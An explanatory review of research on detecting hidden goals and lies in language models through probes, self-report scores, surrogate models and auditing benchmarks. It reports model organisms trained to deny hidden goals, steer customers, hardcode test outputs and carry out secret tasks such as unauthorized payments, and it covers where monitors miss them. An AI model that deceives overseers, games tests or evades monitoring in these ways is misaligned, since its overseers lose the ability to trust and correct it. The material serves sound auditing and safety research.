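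Part of the other three detectors' drop on trained lies comes from their thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.75 for both probes and 0.62 for the unrelated-questions classifier. The classifier did poorly even when an ordinary model received the gender assumption in its system prompt rather than through training. Its balanced accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.85 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The classifier had apparently learned signs of one kind of lie that don't appear in another.

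Internal access alone doesn't solve this problem. Cooney and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations that produced the answers to the same unrelated questions. Its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.76, compared with 0.81 using the log-odds.

### Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood

Later in 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results from probes by training them on FIBS, a larger and more varied dataset (*Telling FIBS*). It contains 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's final response contradicts something it should believe, such as a fact stated earlier in the conversation. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

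The researchers first compared probes with text monitors, which are models that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The agents worked on ordinary tasks, and in some runs they also had secret instructions to do something else, such as sending money to a particular account. On one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The gap was larger when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe then flagged 73% of the steps after the secret task began, while the same model reading its own transcript flagged 30%.

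Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probes outperformed every text monitor, but their detailed results contain an exception. When Kimi K3 was the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of the steps involving an unauthorized payment from text alone, and the best probe flagged 64.5%. The GPT-6.1 Sol figure counts a step as flagged if the provider blocked the monitoring request. Text monitoring does well here because an unauthorized payment is visible in the agent's actions, so detecting it mainly requires the first of the three claims.

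Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. The model behaves normally with free-tier customers, so the same denial is a lie when told to an enterprise customer but true when told to a free-tier one. A judge who sees only the denial can't tell which it is. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones, at a threshold that produced 2% false alarms on honest answers.

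The new probes also did better on the organisms from the June study. Their median AUROC on seven types was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, so the earlier failures were due to the probes as well as the task. However, the two figures come from different questions and honest examples, and the new probe was applied to the denial while the context still included the written reasoning, where the organism states its secret.

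### One model's features on another model's text

A closed model doesn't provide activations for a sparse autoencoder, but its text can go through an open model that does. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, call the open model the reader. They used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE that has 65,536 features, most of which already had a written label. For each response, they ran the text through the reader, computed the activation $a_i(t)$ of feature $i$ at every token $t$, and kept the highest value:

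$$v_i = \max_t a_i(t)$$

The list of these values is the response's SAE embedding. To find what distinguishes one model, Jiang and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared in its responses and subtracted that feature's highest frequency among the other models. A language model turned the features with the largest differences into hypotheses, and a judge model checked each hypothesis against the responses.

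On 1,000 chat prompts, this showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier models. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket.

The features describe the text as Llama represents it. If a person had typed the same reply, every feature would have had the same value. The finding therefore describes Grok-4's writing and does not establish whether Grok-4 has an internal feature for ambiguity. Llama may also miss distinctions that Grok-4 used to produce the text.

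This limitation may not matter when comparing large collections of text. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, asking language models to find the differences directly cost two to eight times as much as using an SAE and revealed smaller differences. The SAE is used to identify possible differences, and the judge's check of the text provides the evidence for them.

### What probes find that questions miss

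A model can also give a wrong answer about something that a probe can recover from its activations. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested this on requests that an AI agent might receive. Each request has three yes-or-no properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. The researchers trained probes on activations from 1,600 requests, taken just before the model begins its answer. They also gave the same models definitions and four examples, and asked them to classify requests directly.

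| Method | Requests with all three properties correct |
|---|---|
| Probes on four open models | 92.5–94.8% |
| Classifiers that see only the request's text | 83.3–86.0% |
| Asking the four models | 54.4–69.5% |

The text-only classifiers (middle row) have no access to the models, yet they beat the models' own answers by at least 13 points. They had the same 1,600 training examples as the probes, while the models had only four in their prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model's own answers by 26 points, and the best text-only classifier beat them by 18. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from the extra training examples rather than from information that the model encodes but can't output.

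The probes' advantage over the text-only classifiers is better evidence about the activations. This advantage was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that asks for a number from a report titled "Current Stock" but already includes that number. The probes got all three properties right on 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. The probes evidently recover something beyond the surface wording, though they also made many mistakes.

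A harder objection is that a model may never use the information a probe finds. Activations preserve much of the prompt, so a probe can often recover properties that the words determine, whether or not the model needs them. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their models use these properties to choose tools. They could do so by removing the direction for "needs outside information" and checking whether an agent no longer searches when it needs to. The evaluation-awareness experiments described earlier needed a similar test, because only steering showed that the direction could affect what the models wrote.

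The objection matters less if the goal is prediction. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) studied problems such as scheduling, where the task is to find the best of many combinations. They asked five open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters about features of individual problems, and trained probes to recover the same features from the models' hidden states. The models often answered wrongly, especially when a feature required computation, but their hidden states still held part of the information. This gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear.

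Here too, the two methods involve different tasks, because a direct question requires an exact value while a probe can succeed with an approximate signal. The signal was still useful in practice, since classifiers trained on the hidden states predicted which algorithm would work best on a problem about as well as classifiers that used traditional, hand-designed features. This application doesn't depend on whether the language model itself ever uses the information.

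### Do models report their own states accurately?

Asking a model about itself is the most direct substitute for a probe. The answer can be useful even when the model always gives the same one. After each denial of a hidden goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

$$s = \log P(\text{No}) - \log P(\text{Yes})$$

A higher $s$ means that the model is more likely to admit a lie. Suppose $s$ is −6 after an honest denial and −3 after a lie. The model then has about a 0.2% chance of admitting a lie in the first case and 5% in the second. A user who sampled one reply would nearly always read "Yes" in either case, but the log-probabilities clearly differ.

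On the eight types of organism, this score did as well as their probe overall. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing lies about a goal from honest denials of goals that the organism doesn't have:

| Hidden behavior | Probe | Self-report score |
|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
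| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Answers mathematics questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The self-report score was less reliable in other tests. When models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions, its results ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models, while every probe reached at least 0.98 on all but the smallest Qwen3.5 model. In the agent tests, the best probe detected more of the secret tasks than the model's self-report.

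Both methods performed worst on the organism that answers mathematics questions wrongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't always believe it has this goal. When they put an example of its behavior earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which they take as support. But only the conversations with lies contained an example of the hidden behavior, so the probe could have responded to the visible wrong answer rather than to a belief about the goal.

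Plain yes-or-no answers are much less reliable than these scores, at least in some models. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B 22 questions about its goals and training. It falsely confessed on four, for example by claiming to have a hidden objective. On another 11 questions, about deliberately underperforming, it made three false confessions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six. Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made none.

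The researchers put the first set of questions to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had a real hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of the models that score its answers. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". It also falsely answered that it had a secret objective to take over the world. An auditor who asked only one of these questions could have reached any of three conclusions, depending on the wording.

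These tests compare a model's reports with what researchers trained into it, so researchers have to infer what the model believes to decide which answer is right. Adding a vector to the activations gives a more direct check, because the researcher knows exactly what changed inside the model. In the earlier steering-detection experiments, models rarely detected such a change until researchers trained them to, so an untrained model's failure to report an internal change doesn't mean it can't learn to.

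## Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers who can't train a probe or trace a circuit in a closed model often do so in an open one and assume that the findings apply to both. This inference has three premises:

1. The open model gives the same answers as the closed model.
2. If two models give the same answers, they rely on the same evidence in the prompt.
3. If two models rely on the same evidence, they process it in the same way.

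Therefore, an account of the open model's internals also explains the closed model.

The first premise is easy to check through an API. The second can fail when a prompt contains more than one sufficient clue. If a film review says "It won three awards" and "Audiences loved it", one model may call the review positive because of the awards and another because of the audiences. The third premise fails for the two XOR networks described earlier, which depend on the same inputs but combine them differently. These examples show that the second and third premises can fail, but not how often they do in real models.

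### Measuring agreement between models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues tested the premises on eleven models. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They queried GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models through APIs. The weights of those three Llama models are public, but the researchers treated them as closed.

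The main benchmark was the validation set of BoolQ, which contains 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt $x$, the researchers recorded the log-odds $\ell(x)$ of "true" over "false". They then deleted one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and computed the leave-one-out score $a_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, the two basic measures are squared correlations:

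$$F_{\text{pred}} = \operatorname{corr}(\ell_S, \ell_T)^2 \qquad\qquad F_{\text{attr}} = \operatorname{corr}(a_S, a_T)^2$$

Prediction fidelity, $F_{\text{pred}}$, compares the models across prompts. Attribution fidelity, $F_{\text{attr}}$, compares them across all the segments of all the prompts. Mechanistic measures compare internal quantities, so they need two open models. Cross-level measures test whether an internal quantity in an open model predicts the leave-one-out scores of another model, which may be closed. The table gives the median over pairs of models:

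| Type | What the measure compares | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Scores from deleting sentences | 0.45 |
| Attribution | Scores from deleting single words | 0.17 |
| Mechanistic | Average attention to each segment | 0.90 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the change in the final state after a deletion | 0.84 |
| Mechanistic | Direction of that change | 0.20 |
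| Cross-level | One model's attention and another's leave-one-out scores | 0.002 |

### Same answers, partly different evidence

The models agreed much more on answers than on which sentences led to those answers. Random noise explains little of this gap, because the noise measured across repeated runs of the same models would still allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.91 for every pair. Median fidelity was only slightly higher when the surrogate came from the same family (0.49) than when it came from a different one (0.44).

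Some of the 0.45 doesn't reflect agreement about the passage. Deleting the question moves nearly any model away from its answer, whatever the passage contains. To measure such effects, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among segments with the same role and position in prompts where the correct answer and both models' answers were the same. The correlation was still 0.18. For passage sentences alone, attribution fidelity was 0.40 and fell to 0.02 after shuffling, so the agreement on those sentences depends on what they contain.

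The comparison omits some of the most confident answers, because the researchers left out any segment for which "true" or "false" was missing from the 19 log-probabilities that the hosted models returned. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically removed a quarter of the segments.

Prediction fidelity was also higher than attribution fidelity in 94% of comparisons across all the benchmarks, which included logical inference, filling in blanks and multiple-choice reading questions. But both varied widely, and on WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-blank task, median prediction fidelity was only 0.22 and median attribution fidelity only 0.15.

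Models also responded differently to new system prompts. On 400 inference problems, the researchers replaced the system prompt with each of ten alternatives and compared how the models' log-odds shifted. The average squared correlation between two models' shifts was 0.09. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which agreed at 0.84 on predictions under these prompts, agreed at only 0.10 on the shifts. An open model is therefore a poor guide to how a closed one will respond to a rewritten system prompt.

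### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 partly comes from mixing questions with different correct answers. Suppose that on four questions whose answer is "true", model A has log-odds of 7, 7, 5 and 5, while model B has 7, 5, 7 and 5. The two models' log-odds are uncorrelated across these four questions. If we add four "false" questions with the same numbers made negative, the squared correlation over all eight is 0.95, because both models separate true from false.

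Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the BoolQ comparison within each correct answer:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap nearly disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when the comparison is further limited to questions both models answer correctly. Part of that reversal is expected, because keeping only log-odds with the same sign narrows their range, which tends to lower a correlation. These results suggest that models often agree on which answer is right but, despite the overall figures, agree no better on how confident to be than on which sentences matter.

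Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate because its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across the 55 pairs of models. It can identify the better of two surrogates without showing that either is good enough.

### When Qwen identifies GPT-4o's evidence

Averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell, from the open model alone, where its explanations would match a closed model's. They used a measure they call support, which is how strongly an answer depends on a single sentence in the passage. If deleting the most important sentence lowers the log-odds of a model's answer from 6 to 1, the support is 5.

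On the one-third of prompts where Qwen 2.5-14B had the most support, the same passage sentence was most influential for both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. Some of this agreement is possible without a model. On the high-support prompts, a random choice would match GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most content words with the question matched it 63%.

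Qwen matched each of the six hosted models more often on the high-support prompts (76% to 86%) than on the rest (43% to 53%). Pairs of hosted models typically agreed 78% of the time on the same high-support prompts, so Qwen did about as well there as another hosted model would. Qwen's confidence could not replace support, because ranking prompts by confidence did not raise the match rate for any target.

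The method works mainly when the surrogate answers "true", probably because the passage usually states a true answer in one sentence. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal. For "false" answers, high support raised the match rate to only 53–68%.

The second limit is that the surrogate is least informative about errors that only the closed model makes, which an auditor may most want to explain. When a hosted model answered a high-support prompt wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, the two shared a top sentence 66% to 80% of the time. When Qwen answered correctly, the rate was only 40% to 49%.

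### Cheap proxies for LIME and Kernel SHAP

Surrogates can also save money when the target is accessible but expensive. A LIME explanation can take 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 prompts takes 50,000. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, put the cost of this for GPT-4o at more than $100. They propose running LIME or Kernel SHAP on a cheap proxy model instead, after two checks:

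1. For each task, sample up to 50 inputs on which the two models agree. Explain both models' answers, and test whether the proxy's explanations are at least 90% as faithful to the target as the target's own.
2. For each new input, check that the models give the same answer. If they do, use the proxy's explanation. Otherwise, run the full method on the target.

Here an explanation is faithful if it predicts the target model's answers. The researchers made altered versions of a prompt and counted how often the simple model fitted by LIME or Kernel SHAP predicted the target's answers to them.

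On six tasks, explanations generated with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B as proxies were more than 90% as faithful to GPT-4o as explanations generated with GPT-4o itself. The paper reports that costs fell by 88.2% overall, though the saving varied by task. With the best proxy running locally, the cost of explaining GPT-4o with LIME fell by 93% for sentiment, 91% for short factual answers and 82% for exam questions.

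The first check is necessary because an explanation can fit the proxy almost perfectly and still predict the target badly. On sentiment, explanations from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, predicted that model's own answers 99% of the time but GPT-4o's only 26% of the time. Explanations from the 3-billion-parameter model predicted GPT-4o's answers 86% of the time.

The check is set to 99% confidence, but it recalculates the confidence interval after every new sample, which gives a bad proxy repeated chances to pass. The stated confidence is therefore too high. Even so, 98.9% of the proxies it accepted in practice met the standard.

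Liu, Yu and colleagues also used the explanations to shorten GPT-4o's prompts, removing the least important examples as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 55% of the examples using the proxy's explanations and 60% using GPT-4o's own. Removing examples at random reached 46%, so the proxy provided about two-thirds of the gain over random removal that GPT-4o's own explanations did. They report the proxy's result as 91.7% of the best result, a figure that doesn't account for the random baseline. The proxy did better at finding examples that an attacker had added to mislead the model. On a sentiment task, removing the examples it identified brought GPT-4o's accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations.

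### Why the two results are compatible

A proxy's explanations can be 90% as faithful as the target's own even if the two models' attributions correlate only moderately, mainly because the proxy study scores predicted answers, not attributions. For example, if a review stays positive in 90% of its altered versions, an explanation that always predicts "positive" is 90% accurate, even if it ranks the words wrongly.

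The choice of models and inputs also matters. Liu, Yu and colleagues reject proxies that fail on a task and use the target itself when its answer differs from the proxy's. Chlenski and colleagues' median attribution fidelity of 0.45 covers all prompts and all model pairs, including those with a very weak Qwen model. The median rose to 0.59 when they kept only prompts that both models answered correctly.

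The studies conflict if a researcher treats agreement on the answer as enough. The second proxy check requires only this agreement for individual inputs, but Chlenski and colleagues found that models can agree on an answer while relying on different sentences. The proxy method is therefore safer for tasks where average performance matters, such as shortening many prompts, than for explaining one disputed decision.

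### From shared evidence to shared internals

Attention patterns agreed closely across the open models, but this is weaker evidence for the third premise than it seems, because two models can attend to the same sentence and use it differently. Attention explained almost none of the variation in leave-one-out scores, partly because it is never negative, while a sentence can count for or against an answer. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores, attention explained 20% of the variation, and 14% for passage sentences alone.

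Agreement between the models was similarly split for changes in the final state. It was 0.84 for how far a deletion moves the final state, but only 0.20 for how well that movement lines up with the difference between the two answers.

Much of the agreement on size is trivial, because deleting part of the system prompt changes every model's state a lot. For passage sentences, agreement was 0.60 on size and 0.14 on direction. Size there still explained 43% of the variation in how strongly a sentence affected another model, ignoring whether the effect was for or against the answer. The surrogate's own leave-one-out scores, which need no internal access, predicted the signed scores better than any of the internal measures.

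*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives further reasons not to infer shared reasoning from similar representations. It compares open models on 800 reasoning problems using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1. Similarity was slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.95) than when they gave the same one (0.91). Models may disagree on different kinds of problem from those they agree on, so this doesn't show that disagreement makes them more alike. The stronger evidence is a control in which randomly initialized models scored 0.86 with one another, compared with 0.61 for trained models, which shows that a high score can come from architecture alone.

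Usama and Chang also found that CKA similarity fell from 0.88 in earlier layers to 0.27 in later ones. They divided the layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Chlenski and colleagues found the opposite trend for attributions, whose agreement was very low in the first half of the network and rose to about 0.40 at the end. Both findings can be right because CKA compares whole representations, while attributions depend only on the direction that separates the two answers.

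There is stronger evidence that some internal directions correspond across models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took the refusal direction from one open model and applied it to another. Two models' activations can differ in length, and their coordinates have no shared meaning, so the researchers fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's on the same prompts. They then added the translated direction to the second model's activations and measured how often it refused harmless requests.

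The translated direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction when the map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect, and a map fitted only on math problems gave 2%.

The 54% result is better evidence of shared structure than the 102% result. When the fitting data includes harmful and harmless prompts, the map captures where the second model represents each kind, and a researcher needs little more than that to find the second model's refusal direction from scratch. A direction computed in the second model from the same number of prompts had 97% of the full effect.

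An API user still can't transfer a direction to a closed model, because fitting the map requires the closed model's activations. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone with that access could find that model's refusal direction directly. Their results support the expectation that chat models generally have similar refusal directions, but don't confirm it for any particular closed model.

Circuits may match across models even less exactly than directions do. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that similar algorithms recur in models of different sizes, although the components that implement them vary. A claim that closed models also copy names from earlier in the prompt is therefore more plausible than a claim about which attention head does it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*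 (2025) similarly recommends distinguishing the aspects of a mechanistic claim that might generalize from those that might not.

### What to check before using a surrogate

The right check depends on the claim. If the claim is about evidence in the prompt, the researcher should take a sample of prompts from the intended use, delete the same sentences from each prompt for both models, and compare the scores. This takes few calls when the target returns log-probabilities. BoolQ prompts had about 8.4 segments each, so checking 100 of them would take roughly 940 calls to the target, fewer than LIME uses for a single prompt.

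The comparison should treat each answer separately and leave out the instructions and the question, since both can inflate agreement. It should also include a baseline such as word overlap, because a surrogate that finds the target's top sentence 65% of the time adds little if word overlap finds it 63% of the time.

The check also needs to be recent. Chlenski and colleagues got identical scores from Gemini in five repeated runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with scores they had collected about two months earlier. They attribute the difference to changes in the hosted model.

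However, if the target returns log-probabilities, the researcher can compute its sentence scores directly, with about nine calls per prompt. A surrogate then saves money mainly on methods that need many more queries, or on very large numbers of prompts. Without log-probabilities, checking the surrogate becomes expensive, because sampling 400 answers for each version of the same 100 prompts would take about 376,000 calls. The published results are also a poor guide to models that reason before answering, because Chlenski and colleagues read the log-odds from the first token of the response.

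No check through an API is enough to establish a claim about a closed model's internals. The closest is a cross-level test, in which the researcher checks whether an internal signal in the surrogate predicts what affects the target's answers. If it doesn't, the signal is a poor basis for explaining the target. A signal that passes is useful for prediction, but the target may still compute its answers differently. The researcher can strengthen the claim by repeating the analysis on open models from several families. If the mechanism differs among them, there is little reason to expect any one version of it in the closed model.

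## Audits with and without internal access

An audit usually combines several tools to answer one question, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. To measure how much internal access helps, researchers plant a property in an open model, then give some auditors internal tools and limit others to queries. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score every auditor's answer.

Comparing audits with and without internal access can make internal tools look more useful than they are. If a model would reveal its hidden rule to anyone who asked, an auditor who finds the rule with a sparse autoencoder has gained nothing from the extra access. *Pando*, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, controls for this by training some models to explain themselves truthfully, some to do so falsely, and some to give no explanation.

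### Truthful and false explanations

Each Pando model makes a yes-or-no decision about an input with ten named fields. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to follow randomly generated rules that depend on one to four of the fields. In a scenario about violating a safety policy, for example, a model might answer "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four levels of complexity and three kinds of explanation, for a total of 720.

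Models in the truthful group learned to add the real reason to their answers. Models in the false group followed their rules just as accurately but cited other fields, such as the user's authorization, that had no effect on the decision. The rest learned to give only the decision.

Every auditor sees the same ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 uses this information to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's decisions that the rule predicts correctly. To get an explanation, the researchers prefill the answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model continue.

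### A limit on what a tool can add

The proof by Zhong and colleagues mentioned earlier puts a number on how much any tool can help. Write $D$ for the ten examples, $V$ for the model's explanation, $X$ for a new input, $Y$ for the model's decision on it and $W$ for the tool's output. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

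Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has everything else. Its unit is the nat. The result of a fair coin flip provides about 0.69 nats of information.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. If the tool's output changes the probability of "yes" from $p$ to $p'$, accuracy can't rise by more than the average of $|p'-p|$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average to the square root of half the information.

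If a tool adds 0.02 nats of information, it can raise accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. A tool can reach this limit when the auditor starts with no idea of the answer. If the probability of "yes" is 0.5 and the tool moves it to 0.4 or 0.6 equally often, it adds 0.020 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. But if the probability is 0.9 and the tool moves it to 0.85 or 0.95 equally often, it adds 0.014 nats without improving accuracy, because the best guess is "yes" either way.

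The limit applies only to a tool's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on the new input, since the weights determine every decision. The proof also assumes that the auditor makes perfect use of the examples. A real auditor may overlook something in them, and a tool that adds no new information can still help by pointing it out.

### Which tools helped in Pando

The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over the three scenarios and four levels of complexity. Relevance patching is a gradient method that changes the rules of the backward pass to get more faithful scores.

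| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a tree-voting program replaces the language models | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

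Prefilled explanations were the best source of information when they were truthful, but slightly worse than no information when they were false. An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind a model will give. On these figures, relevance patching is the better choice when the chance of a false explanation exceeds about 30%.

SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing were never more than half a point better than the examples alone, and were sometimes about two points worse. Only the gradient methods helped consistently, and their advantage was larger when there were fewer examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the explanations were missing or false.

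The tree-voting program in the last row has no internal access. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. It did better than GPT-5.1 with the same examples, partly because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree. Relevance patching beat the program by 2.6 points when models gave no explanation and by 0.2 points when they gave false explanations. An auditor who knew what kind of rule to look for could therefore have gained much of the best internal tool's benefit from the examples alone.

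Pando also restricts its black-box auditors more than an API would, because they can't choose their queries. Zhong and colleagues established which fields affect a model's decision by changing each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and checking whether the answer changed. This method needs only queries, so an outside auditor could use it on a smaller scale. The benchmark therefore measures how much internal tools help an auditor who has a handful of examples and can't get more.

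### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

To explain the results, Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score five of the fields in 80 models that decide whether to buy a car. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was (color or brand, for example), from the field's value, and from whether the model's rule used the field. Only the last of these helps an auditor. The table gives percentages of the total variation, with each column adding to the ones before it:

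| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Plain gradients | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| SAE features, chosen by how distinctive they are | 32.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. Some fields scored high in every model, whatever its rule, and color even tended to score lower in models whose rules used it. As with probes, the activations contain information about the whole input, most of it unrelated to the decision. A gradient measures how the decision responds to each field, which is much closer to what the auditor wants to know.

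The analysis puts SAEs at a disadvantage compared with gradients. It calculated each field's SAE score from features whose written descriptions mention the field, so a bad description could hide a real signal. The SAEs also came from GemmaScope, a collection trained on the original Gemma models, and may have no feature for a rule that the model learned later.

Relevance patching was much better than the examples alone for identifying the right fields, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 78.4 versus 61.6. Prediction accuracy improved much less because the auditor still had to guess the thresholds. For rules with four fields, accuracy was 60.8% with relevance patching and 57.2% without.

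### AuditBench

In Pando, the auditor knows which fields could matter and only has to find the rule. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations, and half from synthetic documents about a model that behaves this way. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either SFT on evasive answers or KTO, which also penalized confessions and made them rarer.

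The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations and ran 16 investigations of each model in each configuration. The baseline is ordinary chat, including control of the system prompt, and each of the other 12 configurations adds one tool.

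Three of the black-box tools, prefilling, user sampling and text completion, depend on control of the chat format. User sampling makes the model write the next user message, on the theory that it learned to keep secrets only when it speaks as the assistant. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which another model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and the auditor gets all the results.

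| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Controlling the chat format made no difference until scaffolding was added. No configuration gives the auditor 100 varied prompts in the ordinary chat format, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the format and how much from the number and variety of inputs. This matters to outside auditors, who can send varied prompts through any API but may not be able to control the format.

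The comparison with white-box tools is also uneven. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools (an activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in words) return results for 50 fixed prompts. The auditor can't rerun them on a prompt that looks promising, but it can give a scaffolded tool a hint about what to try next.

Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and then with SFT. On the models trained with KTO, they averaged 3 to 4 points below ordinary chat.

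The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also performed unevenly. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may reproduce similar documents when it continues raw text. On the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

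### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Some of the AuditBench tools produced good evidence that didn't lead to a correct guess. For a model that passes impossible programming tests by hardcoding the expected outputs, the SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In two-thirds of the investigations with unscaffolded text completion, the auditor never used the tool.

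Other tools misled the auditor. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misbehavior they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on false leads.

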